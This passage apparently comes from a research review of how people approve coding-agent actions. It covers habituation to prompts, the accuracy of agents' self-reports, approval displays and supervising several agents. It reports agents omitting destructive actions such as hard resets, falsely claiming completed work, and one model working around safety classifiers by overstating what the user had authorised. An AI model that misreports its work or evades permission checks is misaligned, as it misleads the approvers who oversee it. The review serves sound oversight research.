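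This helps to explain why developers challenge plans so much more than commands. They put their effort in at the start because they expected it to save them work later. That is a sensible way to get working code, but checking the plan and the tests is weak protection against side effects. An agent can follow its plan and pass every test, yet still delete something that neither the plan nor the tests cover.

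Some of the developers did read everything. One approved every line individually because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Any survey would count this person as a careful reader, but they said they weren't able to judge Go code well. Several developers relied on the agent most in the areas they knew least about, where they were also least able to catch its mistakes.

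The interviews are more than a year old and mostly concern small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is partly why the developers saw little need to watch. Agents now work for much longer without a break, so developers have more to watch but also more to read.

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), a tiny observational study, found the same pattern of attention. Four software engineers used the coding agent Cline, with no time limit, to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four concentrated during planning, and three read back through the conversation to check the plan. Once Cline started to write and run code, two of the four looked away from the laptop. The paper's title is what one engineer said on seeing the text Cline had produced.

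Afterwards, none of the engineers could say how many functions (named blocks of code) the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. A person could approve the script responsibly without knowing the number of functions, but not knowing what the first one does is more worrying. With four people and one harmless task, the study can't show how common this is, though the researchers did watch what the engineers did rather than rely on their accounts.

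### Habituation to warnings

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps repeating, an effect called habituation. Unlike the complacency that earlier experiments found in people who monitor machines, habituation requires only repetition, not trust in the machine.

Security researchers were studying how much of a permission request people take in long before coding agents existed. *Android Permissions* (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 in a laboratory, and found that only 17% of people paid attention to the list of permissions shown before they installed an app. That is close to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused early in a session, though paying attention to a list is easier than refusing what is on it.

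Browser warnings were more effective. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites and a quarter of Chrome's, so people don't ignore every on-screen warning. But they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Akhawe and Felt, quoted by WeLiveSecurity (2013), said that either users were ignoring valid warnings or the browser was annoying them with invalid ones. Claude Code's 97% is ambiguous in the same way.

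Changing how a warning looks can slow habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for three weeks and found that they obeyed permission warnings less and less, but those who saw warnings whose appearance varied kept obeying at a high rate.

*The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. A developer who approves `npm test` forty times a day may therefore be learning to approve `git reset --hard` as well, since both requests appear in the same kind of box with the same options. In the paper's experiments, the effect was smaller when security warnings looked different from ordinary notifications or when people interacted with them differently.

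A harness could do the same for dangerous commands, but only if it can identify them. Before a hard reset, for example, it would have to check for uncommitted work. If it showed the special warning for every reset, including the many that destroy nothing, developers would soon get used to that warning too.

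## How much is lost when an agent summarises its own work?

Developers who skip individual prompts often still read what the agent writes about its work. A coding session can involve dozens of tool calls, while the agent's closing message takes a few seconds to read. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, even developers who looked at an agent's logs mostly skimmed them. One did so to see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". Another estimated that the agent is wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounds so confident that you can't tell when.

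The agent's account of its earlier steps also affects the next approval. Suppose the agent reports that it has saved the developer's changes, then asks to run `git reset --hard`. A developer who believes the report has good reason to approve the command. If the save failed, the reset destroys the work, and the developer will have approved it because of the agent's false report.

### Omission, false claims and misleading emphasis

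A self-report can mislead its reader through omission, false claims or selective emphasis. Suppose a hard reset wipes out a developer's uncommitted work, and the agent then finishes the bug fix and writes its closing message. The agent might describe only the bug fix and leave out the lost work. It might falsely state that the developer's changes are safe. Or it might report that the folder is clean and all the tests pass, which may be true, but the emphasis on good news suggests that nothing went wrong.

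A reader can check a false claim against the trace. Omissions are harder to detect because the report contains no sentence about them to check. Even a reader who carefully checks every sentence may miss misleading emphasis.

### What coding agents leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measures omission in SWE-chat, the collection of open-source developers' sessions mentioned in the previous section. The version it uses has 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, mostly from Claude Code. For each session, it compares the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its last message, which is treated as its self-report. It sorts the steps in all three into six types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing tasks or sub-agents, and other. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the planned steps and the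 claims from the agents' prose.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim matches) / (all logged actions)

Across the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable report, the mean share of actions left out of the report was 0.906, so the average report covered about one action in eleven.

The 0.906 figure mainly reflects how short the reports are compared with the work. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I read all the configuration files" counts as one action even if the agent read twelve files. A session with 59 actions and four claims therefore can't score below 0.93, however well the agent chose its claims.

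Recoverability is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave the model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They compared this list with the log using the F1 score, which penalises both wrong entries and missing ones:

F1 = 2 × (matching actions) / (actions in the model's list + actions in the log)

The mean score was 0.202 and the median 0.143, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Length affects this score too. A list of four correct actions for a log of 59 scores only 8/63, or 0.13. The researchers had told the model not to pad its list with plausible guesses, so a low score doesn't mean it misread the report. A high score wouldn't be very reassuring either, because the comparison covers only types of action, and `npm test` and `git reset --hard` count as the same type, an executed command.

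Approvers can't treat missing detail in a report as a warning sign, because nearly all reports leave out detail. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Does the report follow the plan or the work?

An agent's report might describe what it intended to do instead of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich test for this with a repair index, which compares the report (R) with the plan (P) and the log (L):

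C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|

Repair = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed. |R| is the number of steps in the report. A positive index means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after reading the file and editing it twice. If it reports doing all three planned steps, only two of them are in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. If it reports only reading and editing, the index is zero.

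The researchers also measured how far the work departed from the plan:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Divergence is 1/3 in the example because the log contains two of the three planned steps. In the real sessions, divergence averaged 0.357, and agents did not carry out about 28% of their planned steps.

The median repair index was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the index tended to be higher when the work diverged more from the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions), and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift toward the plan in such cases.

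The formulas produce some of this pattern. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index can't be above zero. The highest possible index rises with divergence, so some upward slope would be likely even if agents had no tendency to repeat their plans. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this limit. Scoring each session's plan and log against a report from another session would show how much of the slope comes from the formulas alone.

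If the drift is real, it particularly affects people who approve plans. A report that echoes the plan looks like confirmation that the agent followed it, and readers are least likely to question steps they approved themselves.

### One deletion among 36 omitted actions

Suppose an agent takes 40 actions and reports four of them, all code edits. Omission is 36/40, or 0.9. If the 36 unreported actions were all file reads, the developer has probably lost nothing. Omission would still be 0.9 if one of them were instead a hard reset that destroyed an hour of uncommitted work, but the developer would then be missing the most important fact about the session.

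A better measure gives each action a weight according to its consequences:

Weighted omission = (total weight of omitted actions) / (total weight of all actions)

Each action's weight in the table is the number of minutes someone would need to redo or repair what it changed. The illustrative weights are 0 for a read, 5 for an edit and 60 for the reset.

| Actions reported | Actions omitted | Omission | Weighted omission | Unreported minutes |
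|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 edits | 36 reads | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 edits | 35 reads, 1 reset | 0.90 | 0.75 | 60 |
| 3 edits, 1 reset | 35 reads, 1 edit | 0.90 | 0.06 | 5 |

The unweighted measure can be unfair to summaries, which have to leave things out to be short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. But the need to be short doesn't excuse the report in the second row for omitting the reset, because the report in the third row describes the same session at the same length and mentions the reset instead of one of the edits.

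Reports usually have room to list every irreversible action, because there are few of them. In SWE-chat, 1,148 actions (0.3%), or about one for every five sessions, matched the researchers' patterns for irreversible commands such as forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletions. The harness could add these to the report from its own log, without relying on the agent to mention them. Omitting them barely changes the unweighted measure, because even if every report left out all of them, they would account for at most 0.3% of all actions.

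Assigning weights is harder than it looks in the table. A command's name isn't enough to determine its weight, since a hard reset in a clean folder destroys nothing. File reads can't always have a weight of zero either. In the earlier invoice example, the important step left out of the summary was the agent reading raw invoice rows and copying them into report.csv. The weight has to reflect both what an action changed immediately and what it made possible later.

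A ratio can also hide the size of a loss. If the agent had reported ten hours' worth of edits, the same omitted reset would give a weighted omission of only 0.09, though the developer would still have lost an hour of work. The unreported minutes should therefore appear beside the ratio. A report can also mention an action without making its effect clear. "Cleaned up the workspace" refers to the reset, so it would lower both measures, but few readers would realise from it that their morning's work is gone.

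### How often the claims are false

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, but their method proved unreliable. They used simple rules to check claims that named a file or command, and had a language model judge most of the others by looking for supporting actions in the log. This method classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. They then judged 99 of the model's cases by hand, without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on only 55.

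The model and the human coding agreed with a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model was far too lenient, accepting 67% of the claims when the human coding accepted only 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3%, although they think the true share is probably higher. The figure shouldn't count as evidence in either direction. Even an unsupported claim may be true, since tests that the agent never ran may still pass.

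This problem affects the omission figure less, because a lenient checker can only err by matching too many claims to actions, which understates omission.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better estimate. One researcher compared 435 SWE-chat reports with the records of the work, and another verified the judgements. Of these reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. This figure isn't comparable with the 35.3%, which is a share of claims rather than reports. The published accuracy scores for the paper's automated detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful.

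Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy", but the health check described an older version. Both agents had done real work, some of it successfully, which made their false conclusions more believable. People had noticed all of these errors, so the sample probably underrepresents subtler ones.

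Correcting a bad report also takes time. Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was 5.6 minutes. They also warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to say less. False claims and omissions therefore need to be measured together.

Developers do catch some of these errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent's behaviour. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.6% of them, and its share grew between February 2025 and April 2026 while the overall rate of episodes fell. Only eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, but in one example an agent rewrote Git history and deleted uncommitted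 work. Some of the paper's sessions also come from SWE-chat, so the three studies aren't independent.

The problem extends beyond code. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents in simulated customer service, where a database shows whether the agent completed the task. When agents failed, they still told the customer that the job was done in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. The figure was 3% in telecom cases, where the simulated customer could check the result. The domains differ in other ways, but these results are consistent with agents making fewer false claims when somebody else can see the outcome.

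Advani also asked other models to judge whether the agents had succeeded. The best combination of judge and instructions scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to believe that the agent had finished, whether or not it had. Advani didn't test people, but someone who reads only the closing message has less information than those judges had.

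Newer models may be more honest about their work. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it completed a task. Digital Applied (2026), summarising an earlier system card, reports a test in which models had to describe a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the newer Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was testing its own products, but the improvement is large, and the rates from SWE-chat may already be too high for current agents.

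More worrying for approvers, the September document reports that in rare cases Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic puts these and some related incidents at fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. An approver who relied on the agent's account in such a case would be wrong about what they had authorised as well as what the agent had done.

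### When the reviewer can compare the text with the code

A pull request shows the agent's description of a proposed change beside the code, so reviewers can check one against the other, which approvers of a single command often can't do.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 (1.7%). The score uses crude signals, such as whether a pull request whose description mentions tests also changes test files. It detected only 55% of the real mismatches in 600 hand-labelled cases, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

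In 45.4% of 432 partial or serious mismatches classified by hand, the description claimed changes that weren't in the code. In 22.0%, it understated the scope of the change. Understatement is a form of omission, and it is the more dangerous fault for a reviewer who reads only the description.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others. GitHub Copilot accounts for much of this gap, so the gap is weak evidence that reviewers caught the bad descriptions. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those. Some may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Across the other four agents, reviewers accepted about 62% of pull requests with a serious mismatch and 82% of those without one, calculated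 from the paper's figures. Many of these reviewers evidently missed the mismatch or didn't think it mattered.

People don't necessarily describe code changes better than agents do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used language models to score how closely pull request descriptions match the code changes, and agents did slightly better than people (0.94 against 0.93 on one measure, and 0.83 against 0.78 on another). But these scores measure general similarity of meaning, so a description that covered nine changes accurately and left out a deletion would probably still score well.

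### Can a better display of the agent's work help?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent browses the web and displays its plan, a description of each step, interim summaries and screenshots.

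In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once and found the display long and tiring to read. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. The agent often estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only half of the affected participants noticed. A detailed record also doesn't help if the agent wrote it and got it wrong. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

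The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's process, a cited summary that linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each display had its own set of tasks, so the differences may come partly from the tasks. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is misleading emphasis, because a sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried some of them out incorrectly.

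For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full list of steps and linked each requirement to its evidence. They compared this design with the ordinary display and reported the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g), where about 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Ordinary display | New design | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
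| Seconds taken when participants correctly found an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy barely changed. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it, compared with 35 of 48 without it. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came from wrongly rejecting two fewer right answers. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new design that the agent was right.

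With so few participants, all three effects are uncertain. The interval for speed includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. The tasks involved judging answers to questions, and people might be more careful when approving a deletion.

But the rise in confidence could plausibly have come from the new design's marks, which showed each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. The researchers based these marks on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick.

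## Does giving approvers more context improve their decisions?

The misleading green ticks came from the agent's own account of its work. Hossain and colleagues instead tested approval displays based on recorded events. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four displays, reviewed actions that an agent wanted to take. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, of which six broke a restriction that the user had set and six were legitimate.

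The simplest display gave a short description of the action, much like a conventional prompt. Another added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. A fuller display also included the user's restriction and a chronological log of all the agent's steps. The last display contained the same facts as the log, but organised them around the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. It didn't flag this as breaking a rule, so the reviewer still had to compare that information with "summary totals only".

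| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

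Approvals of unsafe requests fell by more than half from the first display to the last. Out of 120 requests of each kind, volunteers refused 37 more unsafe ones and only seven more legitimate ones, so they were mostly getting better at telling the two apart, though some of the change could come from refusing more of both. Their confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right, whereas the trace display in the previous section made people more confident in their mistakes.

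### More facts or better organisation?

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Unsafe approvals fell from 66 to 39 as the display grew from a short description to a full log, and from 39 to 29 when the same facts were organised by consequence.

The benefit of better organisation is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the organised display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points (95% credible interval: a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8). If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance that the display reduces unsafe approvals at all. The interval is wide because only 20 people used each display, and one careless person could account for six unsafe approvals. The adjusted differences in comprehension (5.1 points higher with the organised display) and legitimate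 approvals (1.7 points lower) are also compatible with no effect.

The evidence that extra facts help is stronger, because the fall of 22.5 points is well outside that uncertainty. It's less clear which facts helped, since the third display added the restriction and the log together. If the restriction caused most of the improvement, a harness could get much of the benefit by adding one sentence to the prompt. The log takes longer to read, and the median decision took 15 seconds longer with both additions. Testing a display with the exact arguments and the restriction, but no log, would show how much the restriction helps by itself.

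The volunteers were also judging requests against a restriction someone else had set. A user who typed "summary totals only" ten minutes ago probably remembers it and would gain less from seeing it again. The reminder should help more after a long session or when the approver didn't set the task.

Even with the organised display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The restriction and the consequence were both on the screen, so these mistakes happened because volunteers didn't take in the information they were shown.

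### Consequences that pass through several files

The organised display seemed to help volunteers catch cumulative violations, which are visible only in relation to earlier steps. Volunteers approved 22 of 80 with it and 29 of 80 with the log. But some violations depended on a chain of several steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these with each display.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too compressed for such cases. Suppose an agent copies raw invoice rows into a notes file, builds a table from the notes and exports the table as report.csv. "The attachment came from raw invoice rows" is correct, but a reader who sees only the table and the export may not understand how. To check, they have to work back through the files, just as they did with the log. A small diagram of the file's history might help more than a sentence.

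The lack of improvement could also be due to chance. With 30 decisions per display, an improvement of the same size as the one for other requests would have meant only two or three fewer approvals.

### When unsafe requests are rare

Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work, so real approvers would probably miss a larger share of them with any of the four displays. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media who knew that their job was to review requests. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis, which they describe as exploratory.

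A better display is also harder to justify when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose one request in a hundred is unsafe and people approve at the same rates as in the experiment. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the short description with the organised display would stop about three more unsafe actions, but it would also lead to about 58 more refusals of legitimate actions and add nearly five hours of reading. If each needless refusal wastes 10 minutes, as in the earlier reset example, the change is worthwhile only if an unsafe action does more than about four and a half hours of damage.

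A harness should reserve the full display for actions that could do serious damage, such as leaking an invoice file or erasing a database. It should show something shorter for actions that risk less, such as losing an hour of edits.

### Four design principles

Hossain and colleagues based the organised display on four principles. The table shows how each one worked for the invoice email and how it might work for a hard reset.

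| Principle | Invoice email | Hard reset (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the user's restriction | "Summary totals only" | "Keep my changes to the parser" |
| Show the exact action | The tool, attachment and recipient | `git reset --hard` and the folder it will run in |
| State the combined consequence | Raw invoice rows would reach the auditor | The developer's uncommitted parser edits would disappear |
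| Keep every claim checkable | Links to the steps that produced the file | A link to the list of changed files, and a note if their author is unknown |

The harness can easily show approvers the user's restriction and the exact action, because it already has the user's messages and the pending tool call. It should quote the restriction word for word, because a paraphrase could drop a word like "only". It should take the exact action from its own records rather than from the agent's description.

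Stating the combined consequence is much harder. For the email, the software has to track where each file's contents came from. For the reset, it has to determine who made each edit, which Git doesn't record for uncommitted work. The fourth principle is there largely because the third can fail.

### When the summary is wrong

Every statement of the consequence in the user study was correct, but in real use a monitor has to work the consequence out. When Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately on 120 violations, it detected 107, missed seven and reported "unknown" for six. An approver might reasonably take the display for one of the missed violations as reassurance.

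By a rough calculation, the organised display loses its advantage over the log once about 11% of the statements about unsafe requests are wrong. This assumes that approvers allow 24.2% of unsafe requests when the statement is right and, in the worst case, all of them when it is wrong. Seven misses in 120 is about 6%, so the display would still be better than the log. But when some of the agent's steps were missing from the records, the monitor detected only 51 of 80 cumulative violations. How dangerous that is depends on how many of the other 29 it marked as unknown and how many it passed as safe.

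*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see the mammograms throughout, so a link to the evidence may do little to help an approver who has already accepted the summary.

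Showing people arguments against an AI's answer may improve their decisions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to exam questions that were too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong, and 25 people saw each type of explanation. An explanation arguing that the answer was right raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from about 53% to 58% (calculated from the paper's accuracy figures). With arguments on both sides, people accepted 68% of the correct answers and about 47% of the wrong ones. The groups were small, but the idea would be easy to test by adding the strongest reason to refuse to an approval prompt, beside the agent's reason for asking.

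Approvers also seem to decide better when they see the original evidence rather than an explanation of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Participants who saw three relevant passages were about as accurate as those who saw the whole article, and faster. Those who saw an AI-written explanation were also fast, but they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. For a hard reset, the list of changed files corresponds to the passages, and a sentence from the agent saying that nothing important will be lost corresponds to the explanation.

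Whether people check a claim depends partly on how much work it takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats relying on an AI as a decision in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when the correction took extra effort. Requiring approvers to type an explanation when they refuse an action could similarly make them less likely to refuse.

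### Noticing that an agent has gone wrong

Warnings are another way to add context. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents that an attacker had compromised. Participants saw one of three warnings, then said whether they had noticed anything unusual.

| Warning | Noticed something, or were unsure |
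|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Far fewer people could say what was wrong (2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert). The comparison between warnings is less reliable than these figures suggest, because the paper says people were randomly assigned to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but its results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The study also measured noticing rather than approval, and someone who notices a problem may still approve the action.

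The alert helped most when participants could check the output easily. In a web search task, 9.8% of participants noticed something with the notice and 50% with the alert. In an email task, the figures were 9.3% and 15%. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the effort of checking, which fits the research on explanations. An approval prompt that reads only "this action may be risky" interrupts users but leaves all the checking to them.

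Warnings can also falsely reassure people, as a confident summary can. Participants who missed the problem often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some said the warnings made them feel safer.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people overseeing an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent Operator doing eight others. The study counted letting a recording continue as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

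Participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing Operator, on a simple average across the 16 designs. According to the paper's text, oversight helped in 14 tasks, but its results table shows ten improvements, four ties and two declines. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the figures for individual tasks are very rough.

Much of the improvement came from Operator itself. In earlier tests without human oversight, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. Overseers avoided the manipulation 98% of the time in the 11 tasks that Operator had handled well. In the five where it had stopped to ask, they avoided it only 54% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. Those five tasks most resemble an approval prompt, because the agent depended on the person's judgement.

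Participants also noticed less while overseeing the agent, reporting nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several considered only the product the agent had picked, and 13 of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. They often avoided trouble by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. This was sensible, but it means they made better decisions even though they knew less about the situation.

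One participant wanted the agent to present its top three options before choosing. That would show approvers the alternatives, which none of Hossain and colleagues' displays focused on. An approver who sees that the agent could save the developer's edits before the reset can decide much more easily than one who can only say yes or no.

### Making people think before they approve

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept a machine's suggestion, for example by making them wait for it or give their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave suggestions, which were right 75% of the time.

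When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if it simply explained its suggestion and 48% of the time with forcing. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with explanations alone and 27% of the time with forcing. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad suggestions.

Across all the questions, however, forcing made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with explanations. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* reports that forcing also made people less willing to follow correct suggestions. For approvals, this trade-off can still be worthwhile if a harmful action is much worse than a needless refusal.

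Cognitive forcing has had less success with plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind a plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, but not significantly less often than those with no forcing. They were also the most accurate group in the raw figures, but the adjusted model associates examining assumptions with lower accuracy than no forcing. The experiment therefore gives little support for adding such questions to a coding agent's plan mode.

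Results elsewhere are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites findings that forcing can even worsen automation bias.

Habituation could weaken forcing too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text, and that combining forcing with an impossible deadline may leave them less time to think about the most serious cases. A harness could make meaningless answers harder by asking a question whose answer it can check. For instance, before a hard reset it could ask the developer to select the files whose changes they are willing to lose, and run the command only if the selection matches the list from `git status`.

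## How do delay and timing change what an approval covers?

The wait that creates a timing gap has several parts. Suppose that at 2:00 the harness reads the folder's status and asks to run a hard reset. The developer notices the prompt at 2:12, spends two minutes working out what the agent was doing and takes 30 seconds to decide. The reset runs as soon as they approve it.

| Interval | Length in this example | Main cost |
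|---|---|---|
| Noticing the prompt | 12 min | The agent sits idle |
| Regaining the context | 2 min | The approver's time |
| Deciding | 30 s | The approver's time |
| From display to execution | 14 min 30 s | The facts on the screen can go out of date |

The last interval includes the other three, plus any delay between the approval and the action, as when a company sends approved payments overnight. It should start when the harness collects the facts, because the prompt may rely on a status check that is already an hour old when the approver first sees it.

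Regaining the context is the easiest part to skip. The developer could click yes at 2:12 and save two minutes, but they would be approving a command whose purpose they no longer remember.

### Supervising several agents at once

The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how long each can run unattended (neglect time, NT) and how long the person needs to deal with it when it wants help (interaction time, IT). An older formula for robots puts the upper limit at NT/IT + 1. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a machine spends waiting for the person's attention (WT):

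Capacity = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

For example, if an agent works for three minutes between prompts and each prompt takes 33 seconds to answer, one person can supervise at most 6.4 such agents. If each prompt also goes unnoticed for a minute, the limit falls to 2.9.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. They divided the time drones spent waiting into three types. Waits during an interaction, while the operator worked out what to do, averaged 81.5 seconds. Waits in a queue behind another drone averaged 35.0 seconds. Waits from lost situation awareness, when a drone needed help but the operator was doing nothing, averaged 263.7 seconds.

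The operators' main problem was lost awareness rather than a lack of time. It accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest drop, 36%, was under management by exception, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so these differences between versions are rough estimates.

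One version recommended ways to avoid busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. A detailed approval display could similarly cause someone watching several agents to lose track of them.

Notifications should shorten the time a prompt goes unnoticed, because a harness stops at a definite moment and can send an alert. In Cummings and Mitchell's study, drone operators sometimes had to notice for themselves that an aircraft was circling for no reason. But an alert doesn't restore the approver's context. Cummings and Mitchell identified the time operators needed to reorient themselves as a separate delay, but couldn't measure it because their records of mouse clicks didn't show when an operator had understood the new problem.

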